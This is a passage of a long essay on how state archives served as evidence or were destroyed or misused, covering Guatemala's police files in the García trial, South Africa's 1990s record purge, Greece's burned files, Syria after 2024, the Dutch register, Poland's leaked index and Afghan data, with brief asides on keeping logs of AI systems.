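Colonel Héctor Bol de la Cruz was director of the National Police in 1984, and Jorge Alberto Gómez López commanded the Fourth Corps. Either man could be responsible without having been at the market, but prosecutors had to show that he had planned the operation or known of it, and that orders and reports had actually passed between him and his men.

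*Guatemalan Court Convicts National Police Chief* (Doyle, 2013) reports that Muralles presented documents showing that both had taken part in the planning, learned of the capture and helped to conceal it. One document was the police reply to a habeas corpus request, which asks a court to make the authorities produce a prisoner. The family filed the request on June 24, 1984. The next day the police answered, in a reply signed by Bol de la Cruz, that they had no record of García's capture.

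Ball and Guzmán used the random sample to test whether the chain of command was working. In updated figures, López and colleagues estimate that the archive holds about 206,000 documents sent from the police corps to the director's office and 89,000 sent in the other direction. The ranges are very wide, with the first running from 86,000 to 326,000, but even the low figure means that the corps regularly reported to headquarters. HRDAG's *Guatemala’s Bol de la Cruz Found Guilty* (2013) attributes the verdict partly to this testimony. But regular reporting can't show that the director read a particular report, so prosecutors still needed the documents on the operation itself.

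They also had a surprise witness, Miguel Ángel Ramírez Espino, a former officer of the Fourth Corps. He testified that García had come to the unit's headquarters after his arrest and that he himself had heard moans from the interrogation room. That night, he said, armed men from military intelligence took García away in a white van. He also said that the corps commander would inform the director when he turned suspects over to military intelligence.

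In September 2013 the court sentenced Bol de la Cruz and Gómez López to 40 years each. It also ordered the investigation to continue, because the evidence now pointed to the army. The police files contained some army correspondence, but the army had not fully opened its records. After 29 years, the family had convictions but still did not know where García was.

### How the court came to trust the papers

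A defence lawyer might argue that such documents were forged or selected to mislead. Guzmán compared the 667 archive documents in the 2010 case with a sample of police documents from 1960 to 1996. The two groups had similar proportions of fully legible papers, for example, and of papers without an author or recipient. Crude forgeries would probably have looked different, but a careful forger could have copied the usual format, so the comparison supported the collection as a whole without proving any single page genuine.

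His analysis also showed that senior police and joint military-police units had known of about 70% of the García documents, compared with about 30% of those in the sample. Guzmán admits the difference is unsurprising, because researchers had chosen the García papers for their content. The finding still suggested that fairly senior officers were well informed about this operation, and it helped prompt the judges' order to investigate further up the hierarchy.

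The archivists gave evidence on where the papers came from. Since 2005 they had labelled the rooms and containers, tried to log each movement of paper, and assigned reference codes identifying each document's police unit and series. The court therefore had a chain of custody, a documented history of who had held the records, only from 2005. For the 21 years before that, the police had held the García papers without outside supervision. This probably favoured the defendants, because police officers had reasons to remove incriminating papers and little reason to add any.

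The court also heard evidence from outside the police archive. Kate Doyle of the National Security Archive, a private research organisation in Washington, testified from declassified US cables and reports written around the time of the abduction. Unredacted's *I wanted him back alive* (2010) reports that the experts agreed the National Police had a centralised chain of command. The Guatemalan police could not have edited the US records, though records held by another government can also be biased.

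The defence did little to test the statistics. Guzmán had prepared for attacks on his age, qualifications and colleagues, but he recalls that the judges disallowed every question the defence put to him. The court also handled his report rather casually. An assistant gave him the judges' copy and asked if he had written it, and he flipped through it and said, "It looks like it." The case set an important precedent for archive evidence in Guatemala, but it doesn't show how well the sampling would have withstood skilled cross-examination.

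### Why routine papers proved more than dossiers

The police had a card on García showing that they had watched him for years, with "kidnapped" and "subversive" written in the margins. The card was useful evidence of motive and of what the police knew, but it didn't show who had seized him, on whose orders or at what time. Those details came from the patrol chart, map and medal list.

Routine papers were also more reliable on those points. A clerk who assigned patrols had no reason to lie about them, and an assignment was useless unless roughly accurate. The medal list is less reliable because the officers had a motive to exaggerate the danger they had faced, but they had no obvious motive to invent the date and place, and the patrol chart independently matched both. A dossier is weaker evidence, for the same reasons that the Stasi's informer reports are.

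Administrative records are also harder to purge. An officer hiding the operation could have removed García's card, but he would still have had to think of the orders, the map, the chart and the medals, which different offices had produced. Cards made up less than 5% of the wartime documents. If the ombudsman had rescued only the files on individuals because they looked important, the court would not have had its best evidence.

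The AI records most like the police files used in court are system prompts, task assignments, tool calls and approvals, along with ordinary messages between managers. The Guatemalan evidence does not justify keeping everyone's chatbot conversations in case one proves useful.

### The archive after 2018

The trials angered retired officers and their allies. In 2018, under President Jimmy Morales, Meoño and dozens of staff lost their jobs, and Meoño fled the country. The government also made the UN Development Programme give up its role, which ended the archive's partial independence. The next year the interior minister threatened to hand the files back to the police. By November 2019 the archive had 35 staff on short contracts, and the government was refusing foreign aid for it, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

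In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the archive was part of the national heritage and belonged under the culture ministry. It ordered the ministry to provide enough money and staff to preserve the files and keep them open. The ruling stopped the transfer to the police but not the decline. Doyle and Dorfman cite a 2023 monitoring report by a Guatemalan association of UNESCO supporters, which found:

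| | Before the takeover | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual budget | $1 million (2016–18) | $124,000 (2019–22) |
| Staff | 63 (2017) | 21 (2023) |
| People consulting the databases | 5,794 (2017) | 574 (2022) |

The investigations team, which had researched human rights cases, no longer existed. When Doyle and Dorfman visited in March 2025, more than a year into the reformist presidency of Bernardo Arévalo, the archive had 17 employees, including four guards, a courier and a cleaner. It had no website or telephone number, and visitors had to cross an unmarked police car park to reach it. Only one employee was fully qualified to search the database, though the cleaner sometimes helped. Prosecutors sent this employee ten to twelve letters a day, each with several requests, and she had ten days to answer them.

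Researchers could still ask to see files, since no law had closed the archive, but few did, and each request depended on one overworked person. A retention rule that specifies how long to keep AI logs, but not who will pay for people to find them, could leave the logs similarly hard to access.

Guatemala also neglected a separate state archive of more than 57,000 files on wartime victims. ABC Color's *Guatemala y la ONU buscan salvar del deterioro el archivo de víctimas* (September 2026) reported that the archive was physically deteriorating and that Guatemala and the UN were working together to rescue it.

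### What the copies abroad protected

The University of Texas at Austin has put more than 10 million scanned images from the police archive online, and the Swiss Federal Archives hold a backup copy. If officials in Guatemala destroyed or altered an original, an earlier scan could reveal the loss or change. The Texas copy also remained readable after the archive's own website disappeared. HRDAG's sampling data had similar protection, because the coders' software encrypted their entries and sent them to servers abroad.

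The copies protected only the pages staff had already scanned, and the ten million images cover roughly an eighth of the archive. Scanning slowed sharply after 2018, and in 2022 the remaining staff scanned less than 30% of the 2017 total. The copies on a server in Texas also could not replace the investigators who knew how the police had organised their papers and could explain them to a judge. Some forgery claims can be checked only with the original paper and ink.

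Putting the files online exposes the people in them. The archivists estimate, according to National Geographic's *The Historic Archive of the National Police*, that in the 1980s the police held information on more than a million Guatemalans, about 15% of the population. An archivist checks each reader under Germany's Stasi Records Act, but a public website has no such check. The Swiss backup protects the files from destruction without exposing people in this way, though it is less immediately useful to a family or a foreign researcher who can't get into the archive in Guatemala City.

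## South Africa, Greece and Syria: records burned or lost at the change of power

Stasi officers had a few months to destroy their files before protesters stopped them. South Africa's security services had four years, from the start of negotiations in 1990 to the first democratic election in April 1994, and they obtained legal opinions to justify the destruction. In Greece, an elected coalition that included the communists burned the police files on citizens' politics in 1989 as an act of reconciliation. Syria's government fell so suddenly in December 2024 that many of its files were left unguarded. A safeguard against one of these losses would not necessarily have prevented the others.

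### South Africa's 44 tons

Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority ruled through racial laws and a large security apparatus. In February 1990 the government lifted its ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and officials began to worry about what a new government would do with their files.

The National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Africa's civilian spy agency, was the first to destroy records. Over six to eight months in 1993, its headquarters destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm, using a furnace in Pretoria and another facility outside Johannesburg. Very little from before 1990 survived, apart from the minutes of senior management meetings. *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's 1998 report, documents these losses. The Commission investigated apartheid-era abuses, and the law required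 it to find out which records people had destroyed to conceal those abuses.

In March 1992 the head office of South Africa's political police, the Security Branch, ordered its local offices to destroy all their operational records, including any documents showing that the records had existed. The order also covered papers confiscated from opponents of apartheid, which may have been the country's richest collection on the struggle against it. In 1993 two military teams visited every unit of the armed forces to choose records for destruction.

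### Legal opinions and retention rules

The Archives Act of 1962 should have prevented this. It gave the State Archives Service control over government records from the moment an office created them, and made it a crime to destroy them without authority. But it exempted records that "from their nature" needed different treatment, without specifying which records those were or who should decide.

Security officials had used this gap for years, but the archives service found out only in 1991, during a dispute over a tape that NIS had destroyed. The tape was NIS's recording of a 1989 meeting between President P. W. Botha and Nelson Mandela, who was still a prisoner. When the archives service objected, the president's office got an opinion from state lawyers that "sensitive" documents were by their nature not archives. NIS got a second opinion, adding that a sound recording was not a written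 document and so could not be an archive either.

| Date | Who acted | What officials could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, renewed in 1984 | Prime minister, then state president | Department heads could destroy classified records without asking the archives service |
| December 1991 | State lawyers | Offices could treat "sensitive" records as outside the Archives Act |
| July 1992 | Minister of justice and intelligence | NIS could destroy financial records outside Treasury rules |
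| June 1993 | Cabinet | Every department head could destroy "state sensitive" records |
| July 1993 | Head of the Security Secretariat, with Cabinet approval | Departments were to destroy most classified papers they had received from other offices |

From October 1991, NIS's internal rules required staff to destroy paper records unless there were very good reasons to keep them. Staff had to store anything still useful on microfilm or electronically, partly because it would then be easier to erase in a hurry. NIS set a six-year limit on files about covert operations and removed references to the most sensitive ones from its electronic index. In 1992 its managers added that information could count as sensitive, and therefore be destroyed, if it showed that the agency had "violated the rights and freedom of individuals".

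The Cabinet was more careful in its own guidelines. It denied any wish to hide political embarrassment or obstruct justice, warned that gaps in the records would arouse suspicion, and told officials to keep Cabinet minutes. But it let each department head decide what to destroy without needing approval from outside the department.

Individually, several of these rules look like ordinary retention policy. Many organisations set maximum retention periods, delete duplicates and discard financial papers once the auditors have finished. Every state destroys most of its records. South Africa's archives service estimated that it had preserved about 15% of records between 1960 and 1994, and some national archives keep as little as 1%. The South African rules became a cover for destroying evidence because the offices under suspicion applied them to their own files and tightened them just as they were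 about to lose power. A company that cut the retention period for its AI agents' activity logs from five years to thirty days after the first complaints could similarly defend itself by pointing to its policy.

### A leak and a settlement

Verne Harris was an archivist at the State Archives Service in 1993. He later worked on the Commission's inquiry and drafted parts of its findings, so his account and the Commission's are not independent. Harris (2000) recalls in *'They should have destroyed more'* that worried officials told him about the July circular. His director already knew of it but did nothing over the following week to stop the destruction. Harris leaked the circular to the ANC, the press and Brian Currin, the head of Lawyers for Human Rights.

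Currin took the government to court, and in a settlement in September 1993 the government agreed that officials would no longer treat records as exempt from the Archives Act simply because they were classified. Five weeks later, state lawyers repeated the 1991 opinion without mentioning the settlement. They recommended an advisory mechanism so that department heads would not decide alone, but the government never created one. NIS reissued its old guidelines in November 1994, six months after Mandela became president. Until November 1996, its successor agency went on destroying files inherited from the intelligence services of the former "homelands", the territories apartheid had set aside for black South Africans. By then the new government had twice ordered such destruction to stop.

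Harris's conclusion that the destruction would have happened whatever the law allowed is probably true of NIS, but it is too pessimistic about the rest of the government. The prison service destroyed a substantial volume of classified papers because it took the July circular as an instruction from a higher authority than the archives service. The Department of National Education, the archives service's parent department, destroyed most of a set of security files, though archivists had earmarked the great majority for preservation. The Justice Department office that advised ministers on banning people and organisations ignored the 1993 guidelines, and its files survive in excellent condition. Many of these officials seem to have cared what the rules were, and a clear prohibition might have saved much of what they destroyed.

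The Cabinet's own papers survived for a different reason. In late 1993 President F. W. de Klerk's office asked whether ministers could keep them after the election, partly to "keep this information out of the hands of future co-governors". Two lawyers advised that ministers could not, and the papers went to the archives service. Harris suspects that ministers didn't burn them because the press and the new government would certainly ask for them, and because no junior official could take the blame. If he is right, records are more likely to survive when outsiders know they exist and a named person has to answer for their loss.

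### What the Commission could not establish

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission thought that the destruction of state records had probably damaged its investigations more than any other single factor. It could not establish who gave the Security Branch's order of March 1992, exactly what the order was, or whether the Cabinet had approved the destruction before 1993. It found no collection of records from the Civil Co-operation Bureau, a secret military unit set up to disrupt or eliminate the state's enemies. No records survived from an intelligence service that NIS had funded in the KwaZulu homeland, so investigators had to rely on what its former members told them.

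The Commission also faced two problems that searching could not solve. Investigators can rarely prove why someone destroyed a document if they don't know what was in it, and they may never learn that a record existed if every reference to it is gone too. The former head of the Security Secretariat swore that NIS had kept a full set of the papers of the system that coordinated action against apartheid's opponents, but archivists found large gaps when they received them. The official who had managed the papers in the 1980s attributed the gaps mainly to routine destruction during that decade.

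Some of the missing evidence may still exist. The military cooperated fully only in late 1997, too late for a thorough search. In 1999, a Security Branch file on a former ANC leader turned up in a police office that, according to Harris, had reported all such files destroyed. Harris thinks the Commission got the overall picture right but often lacked details of what individuals did. That is a serious gap for accountability, since the two policemen in Guatemala's García case were convicted on details of that kind.

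Many records survived by accident or because someone disobeyed. Three Security Branch offices kept lists of the files they had sent to be destroyed, which at least proved that the files had existed. The prison service preserved its files on political prisoners, including Mandela's. Many Military Intelligence files also survived, and a member of the defence force's legal team told Harris, "They should have destroyed more". One of Harris's colleagues on the inquiry wondered much the same after seeing files that could harm people now prominent in public life. Records of how the state had taken people's land survived too, and the land claims commission uses them to investigate cases. These records have contributed to redress, although they came from ordinary administration rather than spying.

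### The new archives law

Parliament replaced the 1962 Act with the National Archives of South Africa Act in 1996. Harris lists four flaws in the old law that the new Act corrected. The old law left out many state offices, had loopholes in its definition of archives, did not make the director of archives account for which records he chose to preserve, and punished unauthorised destruction with a fine of 200 rand. The new Act allows up to two years in prison. Security agencies now come under the Act, though they can obtain exemptions if the national archivist, the archives commission and the minister all agree.

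The archives service failed in the early 1990s partly because it was a junior office with timid leadership. Its director never ordered an inspection of any office suspected of destroying records and never used the Act to seek a prosecution. The service that replaced it was still a junior office, and short of money, when Harris wrote. A later assessment from the University of Cape Town estimated that public archives authorised the destruction of over 90% of public records, with no independent monitoring. Destroying that share is fairly normal, but the lack of independent monitoring is hard to excuse after what happened in the early 1990s.

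The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that at least 34 boxes of the Truth Commission's own papers had disappeared. Thirteen held the complete public record of hearings on apartheid's chemical and biological weapons, according to the newspaper's account of Harris's search for the boxes. The intelligence minister and the justice department contradicted each other about where the boxes were.

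The best chance of preventing the purge was probably to make a freeze on all destruction of records, similar to a legal hold, a condition of the negotiations. An ANC commission proposed a freeze in March 1992, but the ANC's leaders never raised it in the talks, and the Cabinet did not impose a general one until November 1995. To restrain NIS, a freeze would also have needed inspectors with a list of the files and, preferably, a second copy of the files held by an outside custodian. That copy would have had to be made before 1990, while officials still felt secure enough to keep records.

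### Greece burns its citizens' files

Greek police began keeping files on citizens' political beliefs in the 1920s and continued until the military dictatorship fell in 1974. Informers across the country helped them record religion, family ties, work and social life. During and after the civil war of 1946–49, people needed a "loyalty certificate" to get a public job, a passport or a driving licence. Couroucli and Karamanolakis (2013), in *Renegotiations of Twentieth-Century History*, put the total at 17 million files in a country of just over ten million people. Some files were on people who had died, and some people had files in more than one place.

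After 1974 some people asked to see their police files. Leonidas Kallivretakis, a historian who had opposed the dictatorship as a student, applied in October 1981. Eurozine's *Surveillance state* (2023) recounts that officials briefly showed him part of his file in the minister's office, with police present. Other applicants had no more success.

In the summer of 1989, Greek conservatives and the left, enemies in the civil war, formed a coalition government. It passed a law to abolish the consequences of that war and decided to destroy the files. On August 29, police trucks took them to a steelworks for burning. The socialist party PASOK objected loudly in parliament, although five years earlier its own government had planned to burn them and backed out at the last minute.

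The government defended the burning as a step toward reconciliation. A ministry official told reporters that it ended "the elements that cultivated the spirit of the civil war", according to The Press' *Greece burns files on citizens* (1989). There was also a practical argument for burning the files, since locking them away would have meant relying on the institutions that had compiled them. Successive governments and regimes had kept adding to the files, and much of the state's staff had stayed in place after the dictatorship. Many people doubted that the state would refrain from using the files against citizens.

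Many historians wanted to keep the files. They argued that burning them broke the law on public archives, and that the government could instead keep them closed for as long as necessary. Few Greeks outside the profession joined them, and Greek society was indifferent to the burning or approved of it. Bournazos (2024), reviewing Karamanolakis's book about the files, *Ανεπιθύμητο παρελθόν* ("Undesired Past"), contrasts this with the crowds who demanded that police files be preserved in East Germany and Paraguay. He also notes that the Greek campaign appealed to memory and historical truth, whereas Latin American campaigners demanded justice as well.

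The historians might have persuaded more people if they had argued that justice required keeping the files. The files were evidence of what policemen and informers had done, as well as of what citizens believed. Someone who had lost a career because they lacked a loyalty certificate might have used a file to find out why, or to claim compensation, as East Germans later did. The burning made the refusal Kallivretakis had received in 1981 permanent.

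The government did keep about 2,000 files on well-known people, without explaining how it chose them. It closed them for twenty years and then announced a further twenty, so researchers could not see even the catalogue. Couroucli and Karamanolakis report that the official reason was to protect the private lives of the people watched and the agents who watched them. This suggests that the historians' proposal to close the files was feasible, but also that a government can extend a closure to shield its own agents. More than twenty years later, many Greeks still suspected that copies of the burned files were hidden.

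Some of the state's own security papers also survived. In 2026 the Greek intelligence service released Cold War reports on subjects including internal security and conditions in places of exile for political prisoners, according to To Vima. Proto Thema's *Cold War Greek intelligence files declassified* (2026) describes one report in which an official warned that action against EDA, a left-wing party, would give communists new ammunition. The official proposed prosecuting and temporarily suspending the newspaper *Avgi* instead. Such papers are good evidence of government policy, but they don't show what the police did to most citizens. The intelligence service also decides when to publish them.

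Eurozine argues that "reconciliation by decree" left the state's surveillance habits intact. In 2020 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis asked the privacy watchdog whether the state had tapped his phone. Before the watchdog answered, the government changed the law so that it could no longer tell people about taps made for national security. Authorised wiretaps rose from 4,871 in 2015 to 15,475 in 2021. Koukakis's experience closely resembles Kallivretakis's, but that doesn't show that burning the records caused the later surveillance. The same article describes an international spyware industry with customers in many countries.

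The Greek decision is harder to condemn than the South African purge. The coalition acted openly, included parties whose supporters the police had watched, and had good reason to fear that a later government would use the files. But it could have offered people their own files before burning them, and separated police orders, instructions and records of informer payments from the personal dossiers. It could also have given the remaining records to an independent custodian and banned their use against the people named, much as Germany did two years later. The case for destruction is strongest for the dossiers' notes on family and religion, and much weaker for police orders.

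### Syria after December 8, 2024

When President Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed on December 8, 2024, crowds entered its prisons and intelligence branches. Many people were looking for the names of missing relatives. Some officers had burned papers before they fled. Armed men and looters burned or took other papers, and families and journalists took some as well.

People took records for different reasons, but every removal weakened the evidence. A mother who took the page recording her son's arrest may have had no other way to learn his fate. Taking it also separated it from the pages before and after, which might have shown who signed the order or named other prisoners. A journalist who took a folder may have saved it from a fire, but a defence lawyer could later ask where it had been and who had handled it.

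Syria's new government now controls many of the surviving records. In June 2026 an interior ministry spokesman, Noureddine al-Baba, told Swedish radio that much of the old security and military archive had survived, and offered to help European investigators reach documents, witnesses and crime scenes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syrian gov’t pledges cooperation in European war crime cases* reported this alongside a Swedish investigation that had identified 15 former soldiers and pro-Assad militiamen living in Sweden. Orders or personnel files could help connect such men to particular crimes. Outsiders would need an inventory, as well as al-Baba's assurance, to judge how much is missing.

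President Ahmed al-Sharaa established the National Commission for Transitional Justice in May 2025 to pursue truth, accountability and reparations. In August 2026 it met the UN's International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which collects evidence of crimes in Syria and prepares it for courts. They discussed software for managing evidence and ways to build Syria's capacity to collect, preserve and process it, according to the state news agency report *Syria, international mechanism discuss cooperation on evidence, transitional justice* (Ibrahim, 2026). The meeting came twenty months after the looting, and papers stored badly or sold in the meantime may be impossible to recover.

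Syria's draft transitional justice law could determine whose crimes the archives help to prove. Its main definition covers crimes by the former government and allied militias between November 16, 1970, and December 8, 2024, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Syria's Draft Transitional Justice Law* (2026). The proposed criminal chambers would have jurisdiction over the same period. Another article seems to extend the law to serious and systematic violations that followed from the collapse of security, so it is unclear whether the law covers other armed groups. If it does not, the new authorities would hold files that could convict their enemies but would have less reason to preserve records of abuses by their own side. Someone who burned or sold files on December 9, 2024, would apparently fall outside the main definition, so prosecutors might have to rely on other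 laws.

Syrian courts have begun to try senior figures. Atef Najib, a cousin of Assad, went on trial in Damascus on April 30, 2026, on ten charges over the violent crackdown on protesters in 2011. In such a case, surviving orders and reports could show what a commander knew and approved, if the court can establish where they came from.

A law against destroying archives would have done little on December 8 because nobody was there to enforce it. People needed to guard the files within hours, as the residents of Erfurt did for the Stasi's files, and then quickly list and photograph what was in each room. The authorities can still reduce the damage by letting people hand in documents without fear of punishment. Staff could scan each paper, record where the person had found it, and give a copy to any family that wanted one. This would not repair the broken chain of custody, but it would give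 a court a record to check.

Disorder could destroy AI records even without looting. If a government dissolves an agency and nobody pays for its cloud account, the provider may delete the logs on its usual schedule. Thirty days may pass before the new government learns that the account exists, so the agency would need to have already placed a copy with an outside custodian.

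## The Netherlands, Poland and Afghanistan: records turned against the people in them

Syrian files lost much of their value as evidence because nobody guarded them, but well-kept records can also be dangerous. When German forces occupied the Netherlands in 1940, Dutch officials had just finished a register of the whole population, and the Germans used it to help deport Jews to death camps. A leaked index of secret police files in Poland in 2005 and the data that the Afghan government lost to the Taliban in 2021 did different kinds of harm, but in all three countries, the people named had no say in who would hold the data next.

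### The Dutch population register

Dutch officials designed the register, which included each person's religion, to simplify municipal administration and help social research. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, head of the national statistics office, reported that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave". Young's *Administration II* quotes a 1936 remark in which Methorst and his colleague J. L. Lentz looked forward to "a paper human who represents the natural human".

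After the German invasion in May 1940, Lentz, by then head of the registration office, adapted this system to single out Jews. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, describes how it worked:

1. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupied country for Hitler, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone is known to have refused, and 160,820 people did so.
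2. Officials filled in a special form for each person, copied the information to the population register and sent the form to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague.
3. The inspectorate compiled a separate card index of Jews in two copies. One went to the German office that chose whom to send to Westerbork, a transit camp.
4. The German security police did not want to wait for the index, so they ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists of Jewish residents.
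5. In July 1942 trains began to take people from Westerbork to the death camps.

The old entries on religion were not enough for the Germans, who defined Jews by their grandparents. But through the register they had a card for almost every resident and experienced staff to keep the cards current. In an August 1941 report, reproduced by Lernen aus der Geschichte, occupation officials expected few changes to the index of Jews beyond births, deaths, migration and official rulings.

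*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how states have misused population data, attributes Lentz's conduct mainly to professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism. Ideology seems to have played little part. He was good at registration, and the occupiers gave him more of that work.

### How much the register explains

A far larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France.

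| Country | Jewish population, approximately | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 40% |
| France | 320,000 | 25% |

Seltzer and Anderson think registration and the accompanying identity cards were an important reason so many Jews in the Netherlands died. They point out that Jewish refugees there died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that many refugees had avoided registering. The historian Hans Blom also considered the near-complete register and the hard-to-forge identity cards very important.

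Croes is more sceptical. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, but about 52% survived in Enschede, 25% in Amsterdam and 12% in Winschoten. Registration therefore did not by itself determine whether people survived. Croes gives more weight to the hunt for Jews in hiding. Police and bounty hunters caught at least 12,000 of them in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number had hidden. Survival was also lower in towns where more of the local policemen were pro-German.

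He found no difference in survival between Jews of Dutch and German nationality, which seems to count against the point about refugees. However, his data came from the registration lists, which would not include anyone who had avoided registering.

Croes is right that registration, which was the same everywhere, can't explain why survival differed between Enschede and Winschoten, but it could still have lowered survival in both. He accepts that registration may have made the persecution easier. The register probably helped the Germans find and summon people quickly, while who survived depended a great deal on who could hide and stay hidden.

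After the war the Dutch government removed religion from the register and the census. In 1946 it also told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" so that it could destroy them. The lists that municipalities had made for the German police had endangered everyone on them. Sixty years later, Croes could research what had happened only because many municipalities had kept copies.

### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

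On March 27, 1943, a resistance group around the artist Willem Arondéus set fire to the Amsterdam population registry. The group forged identity cards, and officials could expose a forgery by comparing it with the register. Anne Frank House's *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* says that the fire completely destroyed only 15% of the data. But the register was unusable for a long time, and sympathetic civil servants used the disorder to insert false entries.

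An informant betrayed the attackers, and the occupiers executed 12 people, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*. The deportations had begun eight months before the raid. The separate index of Jews also existed in two copies, so burning the municipal cards could not have removed it. Duplication, which in Guatemala protected evidence from officials who might destroy it, in Amsterdam protected a list from people trying to save those on it.

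### The Dutch collaboration archive

After the liberation, the Dutch state investigated about 425,000 people suspected of collaborating with the Germans. Their files, about 30 million pages, form the Central Archive for Special Jurisdiction (CABR in Dutch). An official opinion in the Staatscourant (2026), the government gazette, counts about 485,000 cases. Courts heard 66,000 of them, and prosecutors imposed penalties in about 90,000 others. The remaining cases, roughly two-thirds of the total, ended without a court hearing or a penalty from prosecutors.

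The National Archives closed the files until 2025 to protect people who were still alive. It then planned to publish the files of suspects known to have died, putting them online in stages from January 2, 2025, with every word searchable. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned the responsible minister that this would probably be unlawful.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Formele waarschuwing CABR* (2024) argued that the law opened the archive to the public but did not require the National Archives to publish it on the internet. A dead suspect's file may describe the religion, politics or sexuality of someone still living. Any number of people could search for, copy and spread such details online, so publishing the files there would do more damage than allowing access in a reading room. The National Archives had offered to let people report unlawful information about themselves,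 but the authority said this would not make the publication lawful. Three legal opinions had warned the National Archives of similar problems, the first in February 2022.

The National Archives held back the scans but put the index online, with the names, birth dates and birthplaces of about 425,000 suspects. NIOD (2025), the Dutch institute for war and genocide studies, called this "worrying and highly undesirable" because people could find a name but not the related documents. The index included innocent people and victims. The National Archives had known this but published a warning only after journalists reported it, according to NL Times' *National Archives knew that victims were in files of potential Nazi collaborators* (2025).

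NIOD wanted the government to publish the scans quickly despite the authority's warning. That would have let families check an accusation, but it would have harmed living people named in the files. A searchable reading room opened on July 1, 2025, six months after the index was published. It would have been better to open the reading room first and publish the index later, if at all.

As of October 2026 the public still could not read the scans online, though publication was likely soon, according to *In het CABR kom je niet te weten hoe fout je opa was* ("The CABR won't tell you how bad your grandfather was") (Willemse, 2026). In the article, the historian Jan Julia Zurné explains that the files show what investigators suspected and whether they found proof, but are a poor guide to motives, because suspects explaining why they had collaborated were often facing years in prison.

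A bill before the Dutch parliament would let the education minister permit online publication of archives about war, genocide and crimes against humanity, though other privacy law would still apply. *Amendment to the Archives Act does not make government archives immune to privacy legislation* cites Charles Jeurgens, a professor of archival science, as saying that files on suspects who are still alive would never go online. The harder problem is the many living people who appear in somebody else's file, including witnesses, victims and suspects' children.

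The Netherlands also had to guess how long people would live when it closed these files for 75 years. A pending archives law would allow closure for up to 110 years because people now live longer.

### Poland's leaked index

Poland's Institute of National Remembrance keeps the records of the communist secret police. Early in 2005 the journalist Bronisław Wildstein copied an index of names at the institute and gave it to other journalists without the files behind it. Someone then put the index on the internet, though Wildstein denied doing so.

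The index, soon known as the Wildstein list, had well over 100,000 entries. It listed secret police officers and informers alphabetically alongside people the police had only considered recruiting, some of whom never knew about it. Nothing in the list distinguished these groups. Each entry gave a name and a file number but no date of birth, so people with common names could not tell whether an entry referred to them.

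Many Poles nevertheless read Wildstein's list as a list of agents. People who had refused to inform, or had never been asked to, had to explain themselves to colleagues and neighbours, and thousands asked the institute for clarification. Wildstein's newspaper, *Rzeczpospolita*, dismissed him. His defenders argued that the institute had opened its files too slowly, and that secrecy protected former informers in public life. The complaint was fair, but the list gave readers no way to identify those informers. Germany guards against this confusion by classifying the people in the Stasi files.

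Parliament amended the law governing the institute in March 2005 so that people could ask whether an entry referred to them. This helped those who shared a name with someone on the list. It did much less for people who were listed as potential recruits, because confirming that the entry was theirs could make them look guilty. A law passed in 2006 greatly widened vetting, including to journalists, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of the law in May 2007. The leak had increased the pressure for vetting, though several parties already wanted more of it.

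### What the Taliban took over

For two decades the Afghan government and its foreign backers collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from Afghans to identify insurgents, keep infiltrators out of the security forces and stop fraud. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of government offices and databases. Journalists reported that the Taliban had also captured some of the US military's handheld scanners.

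The payroll database may have been more dangerous than the scanners. The Afghan Personnel and Pay System recorded soldiers and police so that commanders could not draw wages for men who did not exist. *MIT Technology Review* reported in August 2021 that it held about half a million records with at least 40 fields each, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit. The magazine found that the system had no deletion policy, even for a Taliban takeover. Someone looking for former soldiers could use it to find both their names and the people likely to know where they were.

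Some evidence suggests that the Taliban have used biometric checks. In 2016 Afghan media reported that fighters near Kunduz had stopped buses and checked passengers' fingerprints to find members of the security forces. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that a former military commander said the Taliban had taken his fingerprints and iris scans while detaining him. These accounts show that the Taliban had scanners and some interest in using them, but not which database, if any, they compared the scans with.

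The reprisals are better documented. The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces between August 2021 and June 2023. But the Taliban could also have identified these people through neighbours, paper files or local knowledge. The evidence that they could search the payroll database for victims is much stronger than the evidence that they systematically did so.

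In 2022 German security researchers from the Chaos Computer Club bought several used US military biometric scanners online. One still held the names, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The data wasn't encrypted, so the researchers could read it.

### The British spreadsheet

Britain endangered some of the same people by accidentally leaking their details. In February 2022 a defence official emailed a spreadsheet that he thought contained about 150 entries. It contained details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The government learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted extracts on Facebook. It then obtained a court order that banned anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself, and set up a secret relocation scheme. The public found out only when a judge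 lifted the order in July 2025.

The order may have kept the Taliban from looking for the spreadsheet, but it also kept most of the applicants from knowing that they might need to move house or change a telephone number. A government-commissioned review by Paul Rimmer, a former senior defence intelligence official, concluded in 2025 that being on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban already had so much other data on people who had worked for the old government. This may be right about the added risk, but it is little comfort to the applicants, and by this reasoning each loss of data makes the next one look less serious.

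### Promises that bind no successor

In 1941, Dutch officials used cards they already held, under new orders, and many of them had worked in the same offices before the war. The Taliban took over the Afghan payroll by capturing the state that ran it. In both cases the data stayed much the same while its holder, or the holder's purpose, changed. Any promises the first custodian had made about its use depended on a government that no longer existed.

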